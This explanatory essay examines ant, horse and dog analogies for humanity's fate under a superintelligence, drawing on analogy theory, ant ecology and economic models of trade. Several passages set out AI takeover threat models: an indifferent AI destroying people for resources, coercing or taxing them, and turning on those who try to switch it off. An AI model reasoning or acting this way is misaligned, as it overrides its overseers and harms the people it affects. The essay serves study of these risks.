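# Ants, Horses and Dogs as Analogies for Humanity under Advanced AI

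## What the three comparisons claim and how to test them

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare humanity to an animal that lives among people. They use humans' treatment of this less intelligent animal to infer how AI systems far more capable than humans might treat humanity. Ants, horses and dogs recur in these discussions, and each is associated with a different outcome for humanity.

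People who compare humanity to ants argue that a far more capable AI could wipe out humanity without malice, as a side effect of pursuing something else. Builders level ants' nests to make room for houses and roads, though hardly any of them dislike ants. In the physicist Stephen Hawking's version, an anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project.

The horse comparison is about losing one's economic use. Horses pulled ploughs, carts and trams until engines did the same work at lower cost, and then their numbers collapsed. The economist Wassily Leontief and others after him have suggested that human workers could be displaced in the same way once machines can do their jobs.

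Dogs represent life as a companion. Humans took in wolves, bred their descendants for traits that people liked, and now feed and house many of them. By analogy, humanity would survive, perhaps in comfort, because AI systems liked having people around, but those systems would control how people lived. Samuel Butler made this comparison in the nineteenth century, and journalists credited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with a version of it in the twentieth.

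All three comparisons liken the relationship between a stronger AI and humans to the one between humans and a weaker animal. The AI is usually a superintelligence, meaning one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Politicians use the word more loosely. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he preferred "super intelligence" as a name for frontier AI in general (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). The stricter sense matters for the comparisons because an AI that is better than people at mathematics but worse at plumbing does not yet hold the position over humans that humans hold over ants.

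People compare humanity to animals because of an argument about how humans came to dominate them. The research group AI Impacts calls it the "second species argument" in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The argument is that humans control other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better, so a second species that did both better than humans would come to control humans. Advanced AI would in effect be such a species. AI Impacts illustrates this with an orangutan that uses a stick to control some juice, while humans use tools, structures and coordinated behaviour to control the orangutan. On this argument, humans who felt safe building advanced AI would be like orangutans who felt safe inventing humans.

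That argument covers control but not what follows. A species in control of another can exterminate, employ, ignore or pamper it, and humans have done each of these to some animal. The three comparisons are attempts to describe what would happen to humans after AI took control.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the comparisons' starting point. They class AI with electricity and the internet, and object to visions of the future in which it is something like a separate species. If they are right, there is no stronger party for humanity to worry about. But the comparisons concern what would follow if a superintelligence with its own aims existed, and a reader can judge that inference without first settling whether anyone will build one.

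### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form of an argument from analogy in three steps. A source case is similar to a target case in certain known respects. The source has some further feature. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The similarities support the conclusion but don't prove it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way that other planets might have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and several have moons. In the ant comparison, the source is humans among ants and the target is a superintelligence among humans. The similarity is a vast gap in intelligence and power, and the further feature is that the stronger party destroys the weaker one.

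The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a likeness between systems of relations, which can hold even when the things themselves have little in common. The ant comparison can therefore hold even though people are nothing like ants, as long as advanced AI would relate to people as people relate to ants.

The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an analogy in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse built on his terms in the 1960s. The positive analogy is the set of features that the source and target are known to share, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of source features whose counterpart in the target is still in doubt. When horses are the source and human workers the target, the positive analogy includes the fact that both have worked alongside machines that took over part of their work. The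 negative analogy includes the fact that horses never owned anything. The neutral analogy includes the fact that engines eventually did nearly every job that had employed horses, and did it more cheaply, because it is unsettled whether AI will do the same to human jobs.

The neutral analogy is very large for a superintelligence, since nobody has observed one. How much this matters depends on the strength of the conclusion. John Stuart Mill appears to have dismissed Reid's argument because people knew so little about the other planets, while the philosopher Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because Reid claimed only that life there was "not unreasonable" to suppose. The animal comparisons are likewise used to support both modest and strong conclusions. The modest one is that a more intelligent species can destroy a less intelligent one without hating it, and the way people treat ants establishes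 that this happens. Much more evidence is needed to conclude that AI will probably do this to humans.

Counting similarities and subtracting differences does not measure an analogy's strength. A similarity may be irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which has led to the suggestion that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the ancient planet was probably a better place for life because cold hinders it.

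Hesse's remedy was to require that the shared features be causally connected, within the source, to the feature carried over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this sensible but too strict. Mathematicians reason by analogy even though mathematics involves no causes. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, without knowing of any cause that connected the properties.

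Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps this idea but loosens it. First, the source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the conclusion, which can be a cause, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, meaning that no feature essential to it is known to be missing there. Suppose someone knows that a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and guesses that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha advises listing what the proof about rectangles relies on and checking whether any item has no counterpart in three dimensions.

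### Load-bearing features

The same procedure works on animal analogies. A load-bearing feature of the animal case is one that the conclusion about humans depends on. We can find one by stating the conclusion exactly, changing a single feature while holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the next question is whether humans would share that feature in a world with superintelligence.

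"We don't trade with ants" is a common answer to the hope that a powerful AI would find it worthwhile to deal with people. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) says she thinks the reasoning behind it is that humans are so big, strong and clever that ants have nothing people need, and people could simply take whatever ants did have. But if ants of ordinary size could understand an offer, a householder could promise them a plate of honey in the garden if they all left the kitchen. The ants would eat, and the householder would save the trouble of killing them. If ants were instead as large as dogs but still couldn't understand an offer, people would take more notice of them but still couldn't make a deal. The lack of trade therefore depends on ants' inability to communicate rather than on their size. Grace points out that AI systems can communicate with humans, so the main obstacle to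 trade with ants would be absent.

The result holds only for trade. If the conclusion were that people tread on ants without noticing, size would matter a great deal. Whether a feature matters depends on the conclusion being drawn, so the same animal can support one claim about humanity's future and fail to support another.

Changing one feature at a time can also mislead. A gardener who dislikes ants and also wants the ground under their nest will destroy the nest even if one of these motives is removed. Testing each motive separately would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though either is enough to cause the destruction. When an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, the test has to remove them all together.

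### Choosing an animal to suit the conclusion

One objection to all three comparisons is that people can pick the animal that matches what they already believe, in which case the comparison adds nothing to that belief. Someone who expects extinction can pick ants, someone worried about wages can pick horses, and someone who expects comfortable captivity can pick dogs.

Studies of AI metaphors support the worry that there are many analogies to choose from. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a slave, electricity and nuclear weapons. He warns that proposing one analogy obscures the fact that others are always possible and can lead to different policies. Lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and these comparisons have very different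 implications for whether the weapons are legal. In copyright suits, plaintiffs called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures, while critics of that description preferred the analogy of an art inspector who takes every possible measurement, which suggests that no infringement took place. The blog post *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) makes the more basic argument that modern AI is a new kind of thing, which people understand too poorly to compare confidently with anything else.

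The same animal can serve opposite purposes, because many writers cast AI as the animal and humans as its handlers. The animal entry in Maas's list does this. Darling (2022), in *The New Breed*, proposes the history of domestic animals as a model for living with robots, which she would like people to see as partners and not as Frankenstein's monsters. Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024), in *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, make AI the horse and the human the rider, who holds the reins and bears final responsibility. In December 2026, Ruby (2026) argued in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* that AI has more in common with crops and livestock than with dishwashers. Humans shaped wheat and horses to their needs without building them from parts that an engineer could explain, and in that sense "a wolf is not technology, but a dog *is*." These comparisons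 may be good guides to handling present systems. They are of little use for thinking about superintelligence, because any advice about reins depends on human authority over the animal, and the ant, horse and dog comparisons start from the loss of that authority.

There is little evidence on how far such framing sways people. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured law-and-order measures, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to measures modelled on public health.

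Sinha holds that the language people use for AI distorts understanding and misdirects public concern. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a claim of this kind on 815 people in the United States. Most of them read articles explaining language models or recommendation systems, some of which described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think". This wording made little or no difference to readers' views on losing control to AI, on jobs or on AI's overall effect on society. A separate group of 97 read articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially. This suggests that an explicit argument changes readers' views more than word choice does, though the experiment tested only a single sitting and could not detect effects that build up over years.

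An animal comparison is more like an argument than a figure of speech, so a survey of arguments is more relevant. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts showed each participant one of eleven arguments, including a control, and asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after. About 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. In an earlier round, each argument was followed by counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. The researchers think the counterarguments explain the reversal. If so, the impression an ant or horse comparison leaves on readers will depend on whether the standard replies are included. None of these experiments compared ants with horses or dogs, so the effect of the choice of animal is still unknown.

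The best reply to the objection is that a hand-picked case can still expose a premise. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) describes how critics brought up horses after he argued that AI as capable as humans would not make human labour worthless. Part of the dispute is about comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up the least other output by doing it, even if it is worse at every task. The critics said that horses must have had a comparative advantage in something after engines arrived, and that it did not save them. They chose the horse because it suited their case, but one genuine counterexample is enough to refute the claim that comparative advantage always keeps a worker employed. Selection is a problem when someone uses the animal to predict what will happen to humans. Estimating how likely humans are to share the fate of horses would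 also require looking at the animals that nobody brings up.

It also helps to compare the animals with one another. Humans are the stronger party in all three cases and out-think dogs and horses by similarly wide margins, yet engines replaced most working horses while dogs kept their place in the home. A gap in intelligence cannot explain that difference, so the explanation must lie in other features, such as what the animal can do for people, what it costs to keep, and whether anyone is fond of it.

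## Ants: harm from a stronger party that does not care

In the ant comparison, what happens to the weaker party depends on what the stronger party cares about. Builders level a nest because they give no weight to the ants' interests.

Earlier warnings about AI often assumed that machines would feel something stronger than indifference toward humans. In the 1990s Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on building artificial brains, warned of "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than any human. In *The Artilect War*, he calls the issue "species dominance" and expects humanity to divide bitterly over whether to build them. He said in a 2000 news report, which survives as *Robokitty and Artificial brain building*, that such a machine could easily develop contempt for its puny makers. Because that warning relies on contempt, anyone who doubts that machines will feel it can dismiss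 the warning.

Stephen Hawking's version doesn't depend on any such feeling. In October 2015 he answered questions on Reddit, including one from a teacher who wanted to know what to tell her students about AI (UPI, 2015). Hawking replied that the real risk was competence, not malice. An AI that is very good at reaching its goals is dangerous, he argued, if those goals differ from people's. In his full answer, in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, he asked her to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill, and wrote "too bad for the ants". He wanted her students to think about making AI beneficial as well as about making it.

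The neuroscientist Harris (2016) says in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* that people sometimes take pains to avoid stepping on ants, yet annihilate them when they want to put up a building (Digitalcast transcript). He feared that machines far more competent than humans could destroy humanity if their goals diverged even slightly from human goals. Elon Musk made the comparison with a road instead of a building in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which Ducharme (2018) reported on in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes him as saying that an AI could destroy humanity without being evil, just as road builders destroy an anthill in their way without hating ants. In a later interview he called this a risk, not a prediction.

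### The argument in steps

All three men rely on roughly the same argument:

1. The stronger party has a project.
2. The project needs the ground on which the weaker party lives.
3. The stronger party gives the weaker party's interests no weight.
4. The weaker party cannot resist.

The stronger party therefore destroys the weaker one, without malice.

For humans, "ground" has to include the fresh water, breathable air and tolerable climate they need, as well as land. A project that ruined any of these could kill as many people as one that built over their cities.

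Humans differ from ants on the fourth premise. Ants can bite a builder but can't stop the work, so the builder has no reason to destroy anthills away from the site. People could try to switch an AI off or build a rival to it. That might save them if the AI was not yet strong enough to prevent it, but it could also make their position worse by giving the AI a reason to act against people whose land it didn't need.

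The third premise is about indifference, which people easily confuse with hostility, ignorance or negligence. An indifferent builder knows about the ants' nest and builds anyway. A hostile builder would go out of the way to kill the ants, an ignorant one doesn't know the nest is there, and a negligent one would rather not kill ants but doesn't check for them. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* summarised Hawking's warning as one about computers that "kill us by accident", which sounds like ignorance or negligence, but the person in charge of the hydroelectric project in his example can know that the anthill will flood. Pointing out the nest may stop an ignorant or negligent builder, but not an indifferent one. A superintelligence would almost certainly notice eight billion people, so if it were indifferent, telling it about them would not help.

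### When the builder makes a detour

Whether the nest survives also depends on what it costs to save it. Let *L* be the ants' loss if the nest goes, expressed in money, and *C* the extra cost of the cheapest plan that spares them. Let *w* be the weight that the builder gives to the ants' interests, where 1 means counting a loss to the ants as heavily as an equal loss to the builder. The builder spares the nest only if

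*w* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ants' loss is valued at €50,000. On one site, the only way to save the nest is to bend the road around it, which costs €20,000. On another, a crew can dig up the nest and move it for €400.

| Weight (*w*) | Most the builder would pay to save the nest | Bending the road costs €20,000 | Moving the nest costs €400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | Destroys it | Destroys it |
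| 0.01 | €500 | Destroys it | Moves it |
| 0.5 | €25,000 | Bends the road | Moves it |

A builder who gives the ants no weight won't pay even one euro for a detour. One who gives them some weight will save them if that weight exceeds *C* divided by *L*, which is 0.4 for the bend and 0.008 for the move. So even a builder who cares very little about ants will save them when it is cheap enough.

Kind feelings below this threshold make no difference to the ants. In *Machines making people look like ants*, the columnist Olson admitted that he felt "benign" towards the ants under his paving stones but buried their nest anyway. A hostile builder has a negative weight, and at −0.01 would pay up to €500 to destroy a nest nowhere near the road. The cost of going around the nest can also be negative, for instance if hard rock under it makes going straight more expensive. An indifferent builder will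 then spare the ants without meaning to.

Humanity's loss would be enormous, so an AI could give it less weight and still choose to prevent it. If the loss were a million times greater and the detour required the AI to give up no more, a weight a million times smaller would be enough. But the detour would probably not require the same sacrifice, because sparing humanity means leaving people a habitable planet or building them another home. What the AI gives up by doing so depends on what else it could do with the resources. Whether an AI would care slightly about humans is a question for the dog comparison.

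The rule also assumes that the stronger party will sacrifice the weaker party's life for a large enough gain. People often refuse to do this to one another. A road builder must not drive over a sleeping camper, however expensive the delay. An AI with a similar prohibition built into its aims would spare humans without weighing what it could gain by killing them, so the rule would not apply to it.

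It also covers only one decision at a time. A nest that the road misses may be in the way of next year's car park. If each new project had a 1% chance of needing the nest's ground, independently of the others, the nest would have about a 5% chance of surviving 300 projects. An indifferent party that keeps building can therefore be far more dangerous than any single project appears.

### Wood ants on German building sites

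Builders sometimes take ants into account. Germany's species ordinance lists thirteen species of *Formica*, the genus that includes the wood ants, which build large mounds, as specially protected. The country's nature conservation act forbids killing animals of such species or destroying the places where they breed or rest.

The act also exempts lawful building projects from the ban if the species has only this national protection, as wood ants do. Berger (2024), in *Die fabelhafte Welt der Waldameisen*, describes the practice at the railway company Deutsche Bahn. Planners of approved projects consider wood ants only under the general rules on limiting and offsetting damage to nature, but certified ant keepers have to carry out or supervise any relocation. They dig up the nest and move it to a new site with at least one queen, because the colony will die without one. Even people who mean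 well can harm a nest if they don't know it is there, and a register of nests reduces that risk. Bavaria's register lists more than 14,000 wood ant sites, mainly so that help can come quickly when building work threatens a nest, according to Landkreis Augsburg's *Jahresbericht 2023*.

A single ant nest can delay a large project. In 2025 a Berlin developer asked to move a wood ant nest from the site of a planned district of 2,500 homes, where 993 sand lizards had already been relocated. Berlinboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025) reports that the local authority refused permission until the following spring because the ants no longer had time to settle elsewhere before winter. The refusal delayed the homes but did not stop them, and Asset Physics later reported contracts to build the district between 2026 and 2035. Musk's company Tesla also had to relocate forest ants when it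 cleared 92 hectares of forest for a factory near Berlin in 2020. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020) describes a plan to dig out the colonies with "shovels and little diggers".

These cases show that people sometimes care enough about ants to pay for a detour, though the builder need not be one of them. The Berlin developer may have been as indifferent as Musk's imaginary road crew, but officials could withhold permission, which made destroying the nest a worse option than waiting. Ants benefit because some humans care about them and can restrain those who don't. Humanity could benefit in the same way only if people kept some authority over AI, or if some AI systems protected people from the others.

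It is also doubtful how far German law protects wood ants for their own sake. Berger lists what they do for a forest, such as eating bark beetles and feeding birds. About 110 ant species live in Germany, and most get only the general protection that all wild animals have. Rarity does not fully explain which species get more, since the Rote-Liste-Zentrum, which publishes the German list of threatened species, classes two of these, *Formica rufa* and *Formica polyctena*, as of least concern. If the law protects wood ants because forests need them, it is weak evidence that a superintelligence would spare people who were of no use to it.

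### What has happened to the world's ants

The second premise, that the project needs the weaker party's ground, apparently does not hold for most ants. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) estimates that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, give or take 5 quadrillion. Their total mass, measured as dry carbon, is greater than that of all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth of humanity's.

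Schultheiss and colleagues used counts from 489 studies to work out the average density of ants in the leaf litter of each major type of habitat. They multiplied each density by the habitat's area, which gave a total of 3 quadrillion ants, then added estimates for ants in trees and ants that stay in the nest. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) calls this a great improvement on earlier figures, but the leaf-litter samples cover less than three hectares in total. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) puts ants at about a tenth of the 200 million tonnes of dry animal matter in the soil, which is broadly consistent with Schultheiss and colleagues' figure.

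Liu, Sarnat and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, used DNA from museum specimens to reconstruct how Fiji's ant populations changed before anyone recorded them. They sequenced more than 4,100 specimens from 144 species, according to Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026). The genetic variation within a species carries traces of whether its population has grown or shrunk. The team found that 79% of the species unique to Fiji were in decline. The declines began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and accelerated in the past 300 years, while ants that had arrived recently were spreading. Sensitivity to habitat disturbance was the best predictor of decline.

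The 79% is a share of species, not of individual ants. The total number of ants in Fiji may not have fallen, since the newcomers are multiplying. Islands are also unusually fragile. OIST, the institute that led the work, quotes Liu calling them "a canary in the coal mine" in *Island ant communities show signs of 'insect apocalypse'*.

An optimist can conclude from the global count of ants that indifference does limited harm. Builders flatten the nests in their way and ignore the rest, so an indifferent AI would take over some places and leave most people alone. A pessimist replies that ants survive only because people take little of what ants need. Houses and crops cover some of the surface, but soil, warmth and food remain almost everywhere. Schultheiss and colleagues found ants even in urban parks and gardens, though traps there caught only a sixth as many as in savannas. A stronger party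 that stripped the soil or blocked the sunlight would leave far fewer ants.

The evidence from Fiji supports the pessimistic view, because the species that suffered most were those that could not live with what people did to the land. Comparing humanity to ants in general is also too optimistic. Ants make up more than 15,700 named species and subspecies, and the group can flourish while many of these disappear, whereas humans are a single species. Like the successful ants, humans live almost everywhere and adapt easily, but so far they have had to adapt only to places on a planet that suits them.

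Besides being wiped out or left alone, humanity could be pushed into a small part of the world. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk calls this one possible outcome and points out that humans did it to gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees. Their habitat shrank as humans found more uses for the land, which could happen without any ape being in the way of a particular road.

### How much of the Earth an AI would use

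Which reading applies to humans depends on the size of the AI's projects. A solar farm in a sunny place produces about ten watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Generating one terawatt, about twice what the United States uses in electricity, would therefore take about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. A hundred terawatts would take an area about the size of Canada, and a thousand would cover about two-thirds of all land, leaving very little room for farming. Nuclear or fusion power would need less space, but at thousands of terawatts its waste heat would noticeably warm the planet.

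An AI's projects might stay modest, because many goals need only limited resources and better hardware gets more computation out of each watt. An AI asked to cure a disease has no obvious need for a whole country's land. But some goals have no natural stopping point. If an AI wants as much of something as possible, such as scientific knowledge or profit, another square kilometre always helps a little. If it also gives no weight to the people who live there, even a small gain is enough to outweigh their interests. An AI with a limited goal could also have reason to take extra resources to guard against failure.

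Space might relieve the pressure on Earth. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Musk said that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within about three years and that computing on the ground cannot grow very much. Decades earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that AIs living in space would leave Earth alone for some time, according to Finney (1997) in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. Earth is also an awkward source of raw material for them, because lifting a kilogram off it takes about seven times as much energy as lifting one off Mercury, and asteroids have hardly any gravity.

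But to get to space, an AI would first need factories, power plants and launch sites on Earth, where the existing industry is, and an indifferent AI in a hurry might do great damage before it left. The peace Moravec described was also only temporary. Earth contains about half the rock and metal in the four inner planets, so an AI that had used up the easier sources would have a reason to come back.

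Blocking sunlight is the clearest example of a harm that a powerful AI could easily avoid. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost nothing, so it would do so if it gave human interests even a tiny weight. If it gave them no weight at all, it would have no reason to leave the gap, and the Earth would go dark and freeze.

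## Ants: why people do not trade with them

An AI that did not care about humans might still spare them if they had something to trade. People who object that "we don't trade with ants" assume that the weak have nothing worth trading for, or nothing that the strong couldn't take.

Grace thinks this is wrong about ants because it leaves out the value that trade creates when one party's abilities meet another's needs. A strong party can seize objects that already exist, but robbing an ant colony yields only some dirt and a few tiny mouthfuls of food. Force can't make ants do useful work such as cleaning a drain.

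She lists many jobs that ants could do, such as scrubbing the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, looking for smoke or leaks inside walls, carrying glue to cracks that no hand can reach, and digging a tunnel for a pipe without tearing up the garden.

### What a million ants could earn

Grace estimates what one of these jobs would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms, which would cost about $3 if they accept sugar. Foraging ants usually gather more than they eat, to feed the rest of the colony, so she raises the wage to $5 to tempt them away.

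She estimates their output using meat ants, which strip carcasses. A colony that takes three weeks to clear a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. The ants could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

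The figures are rough, and the ants' advantage is smaller than it looks. A person might sweep a small cafeteria in fifteen minutes, for about $9. A $400 robot vacuum that lasts four years costs less than 30 cents a day, plus a little electricity. Even ants that could negotiate would probably lose this job to a machine. Grace chose sweeping as one of the tasks where ants have the least advantage over people, and ants would have better prospects working inside pipes.

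Grace argues that people do not trade with ants because the two cannot communicate, an obstacle that AI systems would not face with humans. Ants may also lack the concepts that trade requires, or the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier.

People can already communicate with ants in simple ways. Poison bait, for example, works because ants take it for food and carry it home. But ants can't grasp a conditional offer, such as sugar tomorrow if the floor is clean tonight. That is a limit on their thinking as much as on their language, and humans might be similarly unable to grasp what a superintelligence wanted. Grace replies that the two sides need to share only the concepts that the deal involves. For example, a physicist can buy bread from a baker who knows no physics.

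The time it takes to explain a job may be a bigger obstacle to trade. An employer who can finish a task faster than describe it has no reason to hire anyone for it, and a superintelligence might be in that position most of the time.

Grace also concedes that humans could become less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that humans do. She adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so humans might keep some niche uses for a while even after losing control.

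### What unequal parties need in order to trade

Grace's argument and the replies to it suggest four conditions for trade between a strong party and a weak one:

- The weaker party has something that the stronger one wants and cannot cheaply seize.
- They can communicate well enough to agree on terms.
- Both can keep promises, and breaking one is costly.
- What the weaker party supplies is worth more than its upkeep.

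Ants could provide services that people can't take by force, and for some jobs their work would be worth more than the food they'd need. People don't trade with them because ants can't communicate with people or make promises. Humans can do both, but an advanced AI might be able to take what they offer by force, and their work might be worth less to it than their upkeep.

A stronger party could seize much of what humans own, such as land, metals and power stations. It could also force humans to work. Ants can't be forced to work because they don't understand threats, but anyone who can understand an offer can also understand a threat. Slaves could talk to their owners, who used language to give them orders. So the ability to communicate, which Grace counts in humanity's favour, also makes forced labour possible.

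Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about seizure because nobody can steal what does not yet exist. He imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants the zinc that humans produce. It is too strong for anyone to punish, and people have nowhere to flee. Let *S* be what it gets by seizing everything now. After that, people have little reason to produce, so it gets only *s* in each later period. Alternatively, it can take a moderate amount *T* in every period and leave people enough to make production worthwhile. If δ is the present value of one unit of zinc a period from now, taking the moderate amount forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI prefers restraint if

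δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

With invented values of 100 for *S*, 40 for *T* and 10 for *s*, δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But this arrangement is taxation rather than trade, since the AI gives nothing in return. He accepts that the same reasoning describes slavery: a patient owner would feed, treat and educate its slaves if that increased their output.

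The AI does pay in another version of the model, where it has only one chance to take anything. People then produce just enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal, so the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. It will pay if β*E* ≥ *I*, where *E* is the value of trading for the zinc, β discounts that value for the wait, and *I* is what the AI could gain by ignoring people and putting its effort elsewhere. If the AI learns to mine zinc almost as cheaply as people can supply it, *I* rises towards *E* and even a very patient AI stops buying, so the threat to stop work protects people only while their work is hard to replace.

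Humans might also break their promises. Most people would probably keep a bargain with a superintelligence, but some would regard its terms as an insult and try to sabotage it. If even 1% did so, the AI would have to guard against everyone, which could take more resources than the work is worth. The work would also have to justify people's upkeep, because they need food, space and breathable air however little they produce.

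### Weaver ants, gut bacteria and colonial America

Growers in southern China have used weaver ants against pests in citrus orchards since about the fourth century. They hang the ants' nests in the trees and lay strips of bamboo between the trees so that the ants can cross. The ants get a territory full of prey and the growers get better fruit, without any agreement between them.

This arrangement needs no communication or promises because the ants already do what the growers want. Humans could be in a similar position if an AI benefited from their ordinary lives, for instance by studying them. But the growers decide everything, including when the arrangement ends, and many ended it in the twentieth century by switching to chemical insecticides.

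A commenter on Grace's essay proposed gut bacteria as a better comparison. People feed these bacteria, which help digest the food and release chemicals that affect the body. Evolution produced this exchange without any bargaining. The bacteria are much more secure than weaver ants, since no existing machine could replace them. Even so, people who take antibiotics for an infection kill large numbers of gut bacteria without hesitation. People need a working gut, but that need doesn't protect any particular bacterium.

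Even a very old biological partnership can end once one side no longer needs the other. Mitochondria, which produce energy in most complex cells, descend from bacteria that moved into other cells more than a billion years ago. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a biochemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary.

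Native Americans and European colonists traded widely for centuries, although Native Americans are sometimes cited alongside ants as a weaker party with which a stronger one did not trade. Europeans relied on Native hunters for furs and deerskins. In the mid-seventeenth century, Massachusetts accepted wampum (shell beads) as legal tender for small debts. Colonists also bought large areas of land from Native Americans.

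Native Americans and European settlers could talk, make treaties and supply goods the other wanted, and Native Americans still lost most of the continent. Trade contributed to some of these losses. In 1773, Creek and Cherokee leaders gave up about two million acres to Georgia to clear their debts to traders. As the settlers multiplied, they wanted farmland more than deerskins, and they could farm it without Native help. The Cherokee had treaties, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Soldiers still drove most of the Cherokee west in 1838, and thousands died.

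Native Americans were useful to settlers as hunters, but that gave them no lasting protection as landowners. Likewise, a superintelligence might take some things from people even while trading profitably with them for others. In one respect this case is a worse guide than ants, because the two sides did not differ in intelligence. The settlers' advantages were numbers, weapons and resistance to disease.

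*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that large imbalances of power between human groups have usually ended badly for the weaker side. It also argues that invasive species are a better comparison for AI than predators. Predators live differently from their prey, but developers design AI to do what humans do, so it competes with them for the same niche.

### How long an AI would go on trading

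Many critics of Grace's argument accept that AI would trade with humans at first, but expect it to stop once it is strong enough to do without them. Rob Bensinger argued in a reply to Grace that flesh-and-blood humans are the best physical tools for very few goals, so an AI that kept people only for their usefulness would phase them out. He also doubted that AI would ever be strong enough to take control yet too weak to gain from replacing people.

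Another commenter objected that AI could do nothing without humans and that nobody had explained how it would end this dependence. Mohseni answered that AI would have to do all the work humans do, and robots would have to take over the supply chain for computing. Until both happened, an AI that destroyed humanity would also destroy its own suppliers.

Mohseni's model measures how much an AI depends on humans using θ, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. Human cooperation is then worth 1 − θ of that output, and an AI that cares nothing for humans will give them at most 1 − θ of all resources in exchange.

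How much humans need depends on what they can do with it. Mohseni sets human well-being at 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is humans' share of resources and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, both are 1. If AI raises *s* to 20, humans are as well off as before with only a twentieth of the resources, because *sx* is again 1. In general they need a share of 1/*s*, so trade can leave them better off than before AI only if

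1 − θ > 1/*s*

The share offered to people must also be large enough to keep them working. If *s* is 20, humans must account for more than 5% of the AI's output. If robots cut the human contribution to 2%, *s* would have to rise above 50, and once the AI is fully independent of humans, no value of *s* is enough.

This condition does not include the AI's capability. An AI could become a thousand times more capable and still pay for human work, as long as it depended on that work as much as before. This supports Grace's view that being weak is different from being useless. Mohseni assumes, however, that more capable AI will also depend less on human work, which is plausible if it can design better robots.

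People may get a poor deal even from an AI that depends on them completely. If the AI has a strong bargaining position, it can offer them just enough to keep them working. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, the AI can also make them compete, and each group will undercut the others until it gets no more than it would if talks failed.

While AI still needs humans, they could ask it to promise them a small share of everything it later acquires. Even a tiny share could be more than people have now. But a party that is growing stronger has trouble making a believable promise to keep today's terms, and whatever enforces the promise would have to restrain an AI that might later outwit it. Mohseni expects that humans who foresaw a bad bargain might halt AI development instead, even if both sides would have been better off with a promise they could trust.

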